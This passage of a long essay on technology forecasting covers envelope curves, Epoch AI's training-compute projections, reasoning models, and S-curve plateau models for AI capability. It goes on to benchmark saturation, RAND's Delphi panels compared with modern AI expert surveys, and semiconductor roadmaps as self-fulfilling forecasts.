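A forecaster who extends the envelope from year 10 to year 25 expects 1,000-fold growth (58% a year) but gets 100-fold (36% a year). Growth returns to its old rate after year 15, but the forecast stays ten times too high from then on. Even a two-year delay would leave it two and a half times too high. Between years 10 and 15, the performance data look the same whether the successor is late or never coming.

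### What has to hold for the envelope to continue

A forecaster who extends an envelope curve assumes that all the generations of technology do the same job, that another will follow the present one, that it will arrive about as quickly as earlier ones did, and that they are not close to a limit they all share. Any one of these assumptions can fail even if the others hold.

The best-known example of an envelope curve does not fit well with the assumption that the technologies on it serve a single function. Hetman's chart of speed runs from trains and cars through aircraft and missiles to chemical rockets, then to nuclear rockets and interplanetary and interstellar spacecraft, on a time axis that ends in 2000. It puts missiles on the same curve as trains, although missiles don't carry passengers. Apart from Concorde, airliners have cruised at much the same speed since the 1960s, so an envelope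 for passenger travel would have flattened while the one for speed in general kept rising. Hetman also said that writers on the method had been using the same examples for a decade, and he doubted that the method had made much progress.

The belief that a successor will come rests on what Hetman calls a kind of inertia in technical development, with each new system taking over before engineers have exhausted the old one. Ayres (1987) gives a fuller account in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*. A breakthrough opens a new territory, where research yields large gains at first and smaller ones as engineers exhaust it, until they meet a barrier. Progress within the territory follows an S-curve. Ayres argues that breakthroughs aren't random, because engineers generally know which barrier is holding them up and several of them work on it at once. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example,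 filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. On this view, someone who predicts a successor will often be right.

The date is much harder to predict. Seventeenth-century scientists, including Newton, knew that accurate navigation required a clock that a ship's motion wouldn't disturb. The solution was a spring-wound chronometer, but good spring steel was hard to make until Benjamin Huntsman developed his crucible process in the 1740s. A forecaster in 1690 could have named the right invention and still been wrong about the date by half a century.

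Ayres (2006), in *Turning point*, describes a more recent failed forecast. According to a popular theory, each long economic cycle was tied to a new source of energy, and nuclear power would take over from oil in the 1970s. Reactor accidents helped end nuclear power's expected rise, and the age of oil continued. Ayres says the timing of breakthroughs is hard to forecast because they depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Successor technologies have sometimes arrived on schedule, as in semiconductors, where companies planned them together.

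An envelope curve cannot rise past a limit that applies to every successive technology. Ayres gives the example of how efficiently engines and power stations turn energy into useful work. Efficiency is a share of a theoretical maximum, so no design can exceed 100%, and he finds that the largest gains in the United States came before 1970.

Ayres had once defended envelope curves in print because economies have inertia. By 2006 he no longer took continued exponential growth for granted, and he warned that American growth could soon stop. The American economy has kept growing since then, apart from recessions, so a forecaster can have good reasons to distrust an envelope curve and still not know when the growth will end.

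A 2000 article on forecasting discontinuities said that too much had been written about envelope curves and called plotting a straight line on log paper a "no-brainer". It suggested watching for two warning signs, a trend about to meet a natural limit and a pair of extrapolations that are inconsistent with each other. AI may show the second sign, since training compute is growing faster than sales of the chips it runs on.

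### How long training compute could keep growing

In 2022 Epoch AI published a projection that depended on when a growth phase would end. The training compute of notable models had doubled about every 20 months before the rise of deep learning and about every six months since. The faster pace depended on rising spending, which can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely. Epoch AI therefore assumed that growth would eventually return to roughly the older rate, and it set out three scenarios.

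| Scenario | Weight | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Remaining years of fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 75% | 12 years | very few | about 8 |
| Middle of the road | 20% | 7 years | about 3 | about 12 |
| Bullish | 5% | 4 years | about 6 | about 18 |

The weighted average is a little over nine years, which puts the return to slower growth around 2031. An envelope forecaster treats each slowdown as temporary and the long-run rise as permanent, but Epoch AI treated the rapid rise as temporary and assumed growth would return to the older, slower trend. It described the weights as its best guesses and invited readers to substitute their own. It also called the result a projection, not a prediction, partly because the older trend might itself break down.

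The projection has held up well so far. Its median for the largest training run in 2025 was $10^{25.9}$ operations, with a range from $10^{25.3}$ to $10^{26.1}$. Epoch AI's 2025 article *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the largest runs above $10^{26}$, so the median was about right or slightly low.

The projection for 2030 will be a harder test. Its median is $10^{28.7}$, which would require growth to slow to an average of about 3.6-fold a year after 2025. If training compute instead grew fivefold a year from the 2025 median, it would reach $10^{29.4}$ by 2030, close to the top of the projected range. The slowdown hadn't begun by November 2026, but even in the bearish scenario it wasn't due until about 2030. Four years of fast growth are therefore only weak evidence against the assumed date, though they are stronger evidence against the view that the money would run out sooner.

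### Reasoning models as a successor

Training compute grew steadily, but developers changed how they used it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Most of a language model's training had been pre-training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of human text. Developers of reasoning models add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems and gets feedback on its solutions. The finished model also does more computation while answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to this new method rather than to a large increase in training compute.

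Reasoning models seem to be taking over from an earlier generation of AI models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

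The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools. The measures that accelerated cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and supply the feedback that reinforcement learning needs. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, although one could have bent downwards partway. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a faster phase began, but it wasn't designed to show how that phase might end.

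*How far can reasoning models scale* suggests how the growth of reasoning training might end. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1, and released o3 about four months later. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model comparable to o1, used about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations for reasoning training. The largest training runs of any kind then used more than $10^{26}$, roughly 170 times as much. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close that gap in about a year, even allowing for the growth of the largest runs. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, which Epoch AI then estimated at about fourfold a year. The new generation would then face the same limit as the old one, because both use the same chips.

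Epoch AI thought progress might then slow, and sooner if developers ran short of suitable problems to train on. But if most of the gains had come from better data and algorithms, models might keep improving quickly after compute growth slowed. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 also works out at tenfold a year. The slowdown hadn't appeared by then, though the prediction extends through 2027.

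### Two models of a coming plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the most direct case for an approaching ceiling in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They read METR's exponential forecast as a version of the envelope argument, because it depends on new breakthroughs continually replacing exhausted ones. They say the past decade produced plenty of breakthroughs, but nothing guarantees the next one.

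Ge and colleagues first fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already past its fastest point. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise that error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons. Ge and colleagues also measured the error on the same data they had used for fitting, and they acknowledge both problems.

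The S-curve's ceiling gives a better test. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, and the best models had time horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, since corrected, is about 12 hours, and even the lower end of the corrected interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

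Their second model allows for a successor. It multiplies one S-curve for a model's basic ability by a factor that depends on another S-curve, for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(t)\bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, $b$ is basic ability, $r$ is reasoning (zero for models without it), and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then flattens. So a forecaster would see exponential growth up to today whether or not another S-curve was coming.

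The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when METR's original seven-month trend implies a horizon of about five hours, and then levels off. An S-curve less than doubles after its midpoint, so the two factors together could raise the horizon less than fourfold, to under 20 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours. The bound is rough and METR had changed its tasks, but the changes made them harder, which makes a plateau even less likely.

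Ge and colleagues made an exception for new breakthroughs, and said their aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The exception makes the model difficult to refute, because someone can always attribute continued growth to a breakthrough that the model left out. Envelope forecasters, in turn, can always explain a plateau by saying that the successor technology is late. The results could test either view only if its proponents said in advance what counts as a successor and by what date it should arrive.

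Jin, Ni and colleagues (*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, 2025) add S-curves together instead of multiplying them. They fitted three curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950, with midpoints in about 1957, 1993 and 2024. They conclude that the current wave is growing at its fastest rate and will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They expect one before this wave ends, as happened with both earlier waves, so they too are extending an envelope, with only two past successions as evidence.

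Their fit is nearly perfect, but the number of systems is a poor guide to capability. It gives a minor program the same weight as a model that transforms the field, and it could level off because a few companies came to dominate while their models kept getting better. The ceiling is also uncertain because the data end in 2023, just before the estimated midpoint of the third wave, when an S-curve is still hard to tell from curves with much higher ceilings. Jin and colleagues found a similar midpoint in the number of AI papers posted online, but that number also measures activity rather than capability.

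### When the test runs out

A score out of 100 has a ceiling unrelated to the technology. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues, who designed it, reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The next model can score at most 4.2 points higher, however capable it is.

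Epoch AI uses a standard method from educational testing to get around this. The chance $p$ that a model answers a question correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This is the logistic curve again, with ability in place of time. Ability has no upper limit in the formula, so a steady rise in ability produces an S-curve in the scores.

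Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months. If all its puzzles were equally hard, an equal gain in ability over the next 18 months would take the score to about 99.99%. That is a rise of about four points, compared with 93 in the first period, so a forecaster who looked only at the scores would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

Epoch AI applied the method to several mathematics tests at once. If enough models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, results on the harder test can still distinguish a model with a nearly perfect score on the easy test from other models. The method stops working when the best models answer everything correctly, so it needs a continuing supply of harder tests.

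ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, succeeded ARC-AGI-2 in March 2026. People could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecaster who joined the two tests into a single envelope would have to assume that they measure the same ability, just as putting trains and missiles on one speed chart requires assuming that they do the same job. The score also depends on the setup, which made a difference of about 30 points for the same model.

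METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, but in practice the length of the longest tasks limited it once models could handle them. To tell whether a technology has stopped improving or a test has become too easy, a forecaster needs tests that the best models still often fail. Scores that level off at 98% may only mean that the test has no difficult questions left, but progress in the technology itself has probably slowed if scores level off at 40% on several unrelated tests while developers are still trying to raise them.

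## Expert panels from Delphi to AI surveys

Forecasters need past measurements to draw a trend line or an envelope curve, but for some events there are no measurements that everyone accepts. People disagree, for example, about how to measure progress towards machines that can do every job, so forecasters often ask experts for a date instead.

RAND surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answered anonymously over several rounds and saw a summary of the group's answers and reasons before each new round. People who forecast AI also survey experts, but they usually ask only once. Whether this is a loss depends on how the later rounds changed the answers.

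### RAND's six panels

Delphi became widely known through a study run in 1963 and early 1964 by Olaf Helmer of RAND and Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) says they approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor.

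The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per round.

The science panel shows how the rounds worked. In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked for inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and could achieve within fifty years, and they turned the replies into a list of 49. In the second round, panelists divided 100 percentage points for each item among a series of future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the year by which each panelist gave the event an even chance. They then took the median of those years and the quartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers.

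By the third round, panelists already agreed reasonably well on ten of the 49 items, so for those they only had to say if they objected. They gave new dates for 17 of the others, and anyone whose date was unusually early or late had to explain why. The fourth questionnaire gave the majority's view and the minority's reasons, then asked for a final date.

The median dates could shift by decades. For drugs that change personality, the median went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item twice, finally specifying non-narcotic drugs in widespread and socially accepted use. They had also told the panel that a minority expected a wait of at least fifty years, because research had barely begun and the public would resist, but the panel moved further from that view.

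For questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first, so a range of 24 years would shrink to 15. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of the feedback. Gordon and Helmer didn't ask for new dates where panelists already agreed, and they dropped some less important items on which opinions were far apart. When researchers repeat mainly the questions with wide ranges, some ranges will narrow even without feedback, because a few extreme answers were slips or misreadings.

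The people answering also changed between rounds. On the automation panel, 42% of participants answered only one of the four questionnaires, and 15% answered all of them. On the war panel, everyone who answered both the first and last questionnaires either kept or lowered their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years. Gordon and Helmer thought events during those seven months had made the panelists more hopeful.

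### A machine with an IQ of 150

In its second round, the automation panel estimated when, if ever, computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The median date was about 2030, and at least a quarter of the panelists answered "never". The science panel considered a nearly identical item and appears to have agreed that it wouldn't happen within fifty years, if at all.

Gordon and Helmer thought the automation panel's item was ambiguous and replaced it with one that was easier to check, a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. For the last round, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

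| Event | Median date | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Computers become the most significant intelligence on earth | about 2030 | upper quartile "never" |
| A machine comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1995 | 1985 and 2025 |
| The same, with "comprehends" defined by the machine's responses | 1990 | 1984 and 2000 |

The big drop in the forecast date, from about 2030 to 1995, came when Gordon and Helmer changed the event, although they present this as clearer wording producing better agreement. A machine could do very well on an IQ test and still have very little practical importance.

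The later change, from 1995 to 1990, is hard to attribute to any one cause. Panelists had a clearer definition, but they had also seen the group's earlier answers. They had apparently also read a minority's argument that the machine would come within twenty years because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. Some panelists were also new.

Making a question precise enough to answer can remove the concern that prompted it. The original item doesn't appear in the final results, and many panelists' doubts that computers would ever become the leading intelligence on earth are missing from the chart of the panel's conclusions. A planner who read only that chart would have seen fairly good agreement that high-IQ machines would arrive around 1990.

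Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, that too many panelists came and went, and that people had answered outside their competence. One participant complained that two people who agreed completely about technology and politics could still give opposite answers because they had read the question differently.

### The spread of dates in 1964 and 2026

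The panels disagreed more about distant events, and they did so in a fairly regular way. On average, the quartile range was as wide as the median date was far off, and the median lay about a third of the way along it. For an event with a median $x$ years away, this gives

$$\text{lower quartile} = x - \frac{x}{3} = \frac{2x}{3}, \qquad \text{upper quartile} = x + \frac{2x}{3} = \frac{5x}{3}$$

By the rule, an event with a median forecast of 2000, 36 years ahead, would have quartiles at about 1988 and 2024. For the IQ machine, which had a final median of 1990, 26 years ahead, the rule gives about 1981 and 2007. The actual quartiles were 1984 and 2000, so the panel agreed more closely than usual.

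The 1964 rule provides a benchmark for a current forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' date is 24 years away, so the rule puts the quartiles 16 and 40 years away, at 2042 and 2066.

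The Institute's experts were much less certain than those dates suggest. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would come before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. This estimate is rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. If the chance then rises steadily until 2100, an expert with these views would give a 75% chance of AGI by about 2094, 28 years after the rule's upper quartile.

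Part of the gap comes from comparing two kinds of spread. Gordon and Helmer's quartiles show how far apart people's even-chance dates were, while the 80% shows how much doubt a typical expert had. A fairer comparison uses the year by which the 1964 panelists were 90% confident, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as their even-chance year. At that ratio, someone whose even-chance year was 2050 would be 90% confident by about 2069. An even-chance year of 2060, which allows for the possibility that AGI doesn't come this century, would still give 90% by about 2087. The Institute's median expert was only 80% confident that AGI would come by 2100.

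So AI experts now leave much more room for a very late date than RAND's panelists did for the events on their lists. This may be because AGI is harder to predict than most of those events, or because today's experts are more cautious about what they know, but the comparison doesn't show which.

A chart of experts' best guesses shows how much they disagree, but not how uncertain each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two for the Institute's panel. Across all the questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. With that split, the full spread of possible outcomes is about 1.4 times as wide as the spread of best guesses, since doubling the variance multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$.

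### Testing Delphi on students

Because nobody in 1964 could check a forecast for 1990, RAND tested Delphi on questions with known answers. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reports experiments from the previous year with students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles. He and his colleagues asked them, for example, how many telephones Africa had in 1965 and how many women were serving in the US Marines at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which often differed by a factor of 10,000 on the same question.

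The students then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. When it changed, it improved 64% of the time, though the improvement was usually small.

Reconsidering answers without feedback didn't make them more accurate. Dalkey had two groups answer a second time this way. In one, nine medians improved and nine got worse. In the other, four improved and seven got worse. He also compared Delphi with open discussion on 20 questions. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 and the discussion groups on seven, which is too small a difference to show which method is more accurate.

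According to Dalkey, the group improved because students who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it, and those who changed it mostly moved towards the group. Suppose the true answer is 100. Five people guess 110 and keep that answer, while five others guess 150, so the average is 130. If the second five move halfway towards the average, to 140, the new average is 125, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything about the subject.

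Even when a panel converges through conformity rather than learning, its forecast can improve, as long as the people who give way know less than those who don't. If the best-informed person in the group is also the most willing to compromise, conformity makes the forecast worse.

Dalkey also found some sign of learning. Among students whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. But the students' answers moved much more strongly toward the median than toward the truth, and he concluded that they had converged too much. After feedback, the same amount of disagreement went with a larger error than before. Readers who treat the narrow range in a final Delphi round as a measure of accuracy will therefore be overconfident.

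Dalkey's least expected result was that asking for reasons and passing them on didn't make the answers more accurate. Delphi's designers had hoped that an expert with an unusual view would bring up a fact the others had overlooked. The result may not apply to experts, because an engineer may know that a component doesn't work, while a student who guesses high on the number of telephones in Africa has little evidence to offer. Dalkey pointed out that he had fed back opinions and no hard information.

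In two of the experiments, the students gave a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. When Dalkey combined these, the spread was three times as wide as for single guesses. The factor was only 1.4 for the Institute's experts, though the questions and the people were very different. Both results are good reasons to ask each respondent for a range or a set of probabilities.

### Sackman's attack and the later evidence

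Delphi spread quickly despite these mixed results. In 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred studies had recently finished, were under way or were planned. Five years later RAND published *Delphi Assessment*, an attack on the method by one of its own researchers. Sackman (1974) judged about 150 studies by the standards that psychologists applied to questionnaires and experiments.

Delphi did badly on almost all of them. Researchers chose their experts in ways that nobody else could repeat, wrote vague questions, and accepted snap judgments on complicated matters. They seldom checked the results against outside evidence. Sackman also found considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers, which would mean that calling the panelists experts gave the forecasts authority without making them any better. He described the panels' agreement as "manipulated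 group suggestion rather than real consensus".

Several of these criticisms apply to the 1964 study. More than half of its participants had ties to RAND, and nobody could say what population they represented. Only panelists who gave unusual dates had to explain them, which put pressure on dissenters. A busy panelist could avoid writing an explanation by moving the date a few years.

Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice", and that organisations should stop using it until experiments had shown that it worked. The "probably" matters because he hadn't surveyed all the applications, and he said he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. Nor did he compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, such as the committees that planners might rely on instead. Gordon and Helmer had defended Delphi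 by making that comparison, arguing that most of the objections applied even more strongly to less systematic ways of using expert judgment.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments published up to then that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than groups that met and talked in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.

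If Delphi were no better than averaging, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a count of wins doesn't show how large the gains were, and researchers may have left disappointing experiments unpublished. Many of the experiments also used students and a simplified procedure, much as Dalkey had.

The review counters one of Sackman's criticisms by suggesting that feedback makes a group's answers more accurate on average, at least when someone can check them. It gives much less support to a panel's forecast of a date 25 years away. Panelists forecasting that far ahead may all share the same mistaken assumption, and more rounds could make them more confident in it.

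### Surveys of AI experts

Dalkey lists three features of Delphi: anonymous answers, controlled feedback between rounds, and a statistical summary that represents everyone's final opinion. AI surveys nearly always have the summary and usually keep individual answers confidential, so they differ mainly in their feedback.

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The last survey had 2,778 respondents, about 34 times as many as the RAND study. It was a poll in which each person answered once, without seeing anyone else's views, and was neither rewarded for accuracy nor penalized for error. It met Sackman's demands better than Delphi did, because AI Impacts drew its respondents from a defined population and another team could repeat the procedure. Still, only about 15% of those invited responded, compared with 55% in the RAND study.

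In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with about 2060 in the 2022 survey. For a similar question, about when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap, five times as large as the shift between the two surveys, must come largely from how people understood the questions.

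AI Impacts also found that researchers gave later dates when asked for the chance of success by a certain year than when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%. It assigned the two wordings to different people at random, so it could attribute the difference to the wording. The RAND study was a weaker experiment in this respect, because Gordon and Helmer changed the wording, the feedback and some of the panelists at the same time.

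Surveying thousands of people doesn't remove this kind of error. Dalkey found that larger groups were more accurate, at least up to 29 people, because individual mistakes partly cancelled out. But the errors were bigger than random variation could explain, which suggests that many people made the same mistakes. If most respondents think of an occupation as more than its tasks, most of another thousand respondents will too.

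The Forecasting Research Institute uses two other designs. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the Institute, says that 169 people took part over four months, roughly half superforecasters and half experts. They first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The Institute offered rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

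Its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is meant to run for three years. According to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts answer questions every month, and by late 2025 they had written much of a 1.7-million-word collection of explanations. At that time, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. In most of its forecasts, the panel expected much slower progress than the AI company leaders who warned that superintelligence was close.

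| | RAND, 1963–64 | AI Impacts, 2023 | Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Current expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 82 in six panels | 2,778 | 169 | 339 experts |
| Contact between them | none, except through written summaries | none | discussion in teams | separate answers |
| Chances to revise | usually two | none | three further stages | an occasional repeated question |
| Feedback before revising | medians, ranges and reasons | none | other people's forecasts and arguments | no set round of feedback |
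| Reasons | from people with unusual dates | no exchange of reasons | from participants generally | the Institute collects and summarises them |

The tournament is the closest to Delphi in substance. Participants made an independent forecast, saw other people's reasons and had several chances to revise. Delphi's inventors, who wanted to prevent a forceful or persistent member from swaying the rest, would have objected to the teams.

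The current panel is a series of polls of the same people. In the eighth wave, in spring 2026, the Institute repeated a question for the first time. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, and much had happened in AI since the Institute first asked it in summer 2025. A change in the answers could be due to those events, as Gordon and Helmer believed of changes on their war panel, or to what panelists had read of one another's views.

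METR (2025) worked with the Institute on a smaller pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, only slightly more people than answered a typical RAND questionnaire. The participants predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if certain hypothetical developments took place. RAND's weapons panel had similarly given dates with and without a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, it expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. Such questions help to locate a disagreement, because two people may expect the same consequences from a technical result and differ only on whether it will happen.

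### When experts predict one another

When a panel forecasts events decades away, its members can't be scored against the outcome until then. One solution is to have panelists predict the panel's own later judgment. The Institute's date of 2050 is such a prediction. It marks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so it includes any delay before the doubters accept that it has arrived. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about it, should answer 2050.

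The Institute itself once misread answers of this kind. In the panel's first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. It at first reported the answers as the chances of the three scenarios. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress while believing it had no chance of happening. Panelists also had no way to say that none of the three descriptions fitted.

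According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader then pointed out the problem, another published a detailed explanation, and the Institute corrected both its report and the announcement. This was possible because the work was public. RAND's study also included its questionnaires in an appendix, but a reader in 1964 had no quick way to get a correction to everyone who had seen the results.

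### Learning, conformity and stubbornness

Gordon and Helmer said that Delphi replaced the pressure of a meeting with a "milder form of anonymous social pressure", since panelists could see where the group stood. They regretted that they hadn't pressed panelists with minority views harder for reasons, or given the others a chance to criticise those reasons. They thought an extra round for that purpose would have been worth the trouble.

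The Persuasion Tournament came close to testing this. Participants had months to argue and an incentive to argue well, but their views converged very little, and the organisers reported that few people had changed their minds. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

This suggests that the narrowing in the RAND study came partly from its procedure, and that exchanging arguments doesn't by itself produce agreement. Gordon and Helmer repeatedly showed panelists a range and asked those outside it to explain their answers. The tournament rewarded people for persuading others, which may have made them defend their positions. The topics also differed, since a person's view of extinction from AI depends on broader beliefs about technology and human institutions that are hard to shift in four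 months.

A lack of convergence protects a forecast from false agreement, but it leaves policymakers with two numbers and no good way to choose between them. Averaging the numbers doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how many experts and superforecasters the organisers invited. And if either group knew something the other didn't, they failed to convey it in four months of discussion.

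AI Impacts surveys its respondents separately, which prevents conformity but also keeps them from learning from one another. Judging by Dalkey's evidence, this loses only a little accuracy. The loss might be larger with experts, especially on technical questions where a few people have recent results that the rest haven't seen.

Organisers can publish the first, independent answers beside the final ones, whatever the panel's design. In 1974, Sackman asked whether it was misleading to show only the quartile range of the last round, and whether reports should also show the full spread of the first. Readers who see both rounds can tell how much the experts agreed before they learned each other's views.

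Dalkey's use of control groups would also suit a panel that meets every month. The Institute could show the group's median and reasons to a randomly chosen half of its experts, then ask both halves to answer again. On questions about the next six months, it would soon know whether the feedback had made the first half more accurate or had only brought their answers closer together.

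## Roadmaps and forecasts that affect their own outcome

Panelists may change their forecasts after seeing one another's answers. A forecast may also change the event itself, since some people outside the panel who see it can bring the event about or prevent it. Trend lines can have the same effect. Chip companies used Moore's law as a timetable, and AI developers now publish dates for their own future systems.

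### How each one fails

In 1994 American chip companies gave 1998 as the year of the first memory chips with features 0.25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. That generation arrived about a year early, which made the date wrong as a forecast but meant the companies had beaten it as a target.

The date was part of a roadmap. Garcia (1997), in *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping*, defines a roadmap as the result of cooperative planning, in which the members of an industry agree on performance targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a common path for research. Such a plan can also fail if companies ignore it or if their contributions aren't ready at the same time. For example, one supplier may finish a machine for printing smaller circuits two years before anyone can make the chemicals it needs. Even if the companies coordinate well, they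 can still get every date wrong.

A missed date is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was a forecast or a target. A missed forecast means the forecaster misjudged something. A company can miss a target because the work was harder than it expected or because it chose to spend the money elsewhere, and outsiders learn much about the technology only in the first case.

Publishers don't always make clear whether a roadmap is meant only to assess technology or also to guide its development. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), part of the last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, opens with a notice that the roadmap is for "technology assessment only". But Lobner's *2015 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) and Moore's Law* reports that when the Semiconductor Industry Association released that edition, it said the aim was to find future obstacles so that companies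 and researchers could work together to overcome them.

### A timetable for smaller transistors

Moore said in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, that his law had in one respect become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. He also thought the curve had helped his Japanese rivals. Once they understood that each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, they knew where the industry was going and could plan for it.

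Staying on the curve became harder as the industry split into specialized companies. Slides in a 2004 report by the roadmap committee of JEITA, a Japanese industry association, contrast the integrated company of 1965 with newer firms that only design chips or only manufacture them for others. A chipmaker that wanted to move to smaller features now depended on other companies to have the equipment and materials ready.

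American companies set up the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, with the Defense Department paying half of a planned $200 million a year. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how the consortium and its partners began writing roadmaps. In 1991 a government advisory committee held a workshop, MicroTech 2000, on whether the country could reach 0.12 micrometres sooner than forecasters expected. The participants thought it was technically possible, but people in the industry questioned whether it was worth the money. The next year, the Semiconductor Industry Association produced a 15-year roadmap that followed historical trends.

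| Smallest feature (micrometres) | MicroTech 2000 date | 1992 roadmap date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 |
| 0.12 | 2000 | 2004 |

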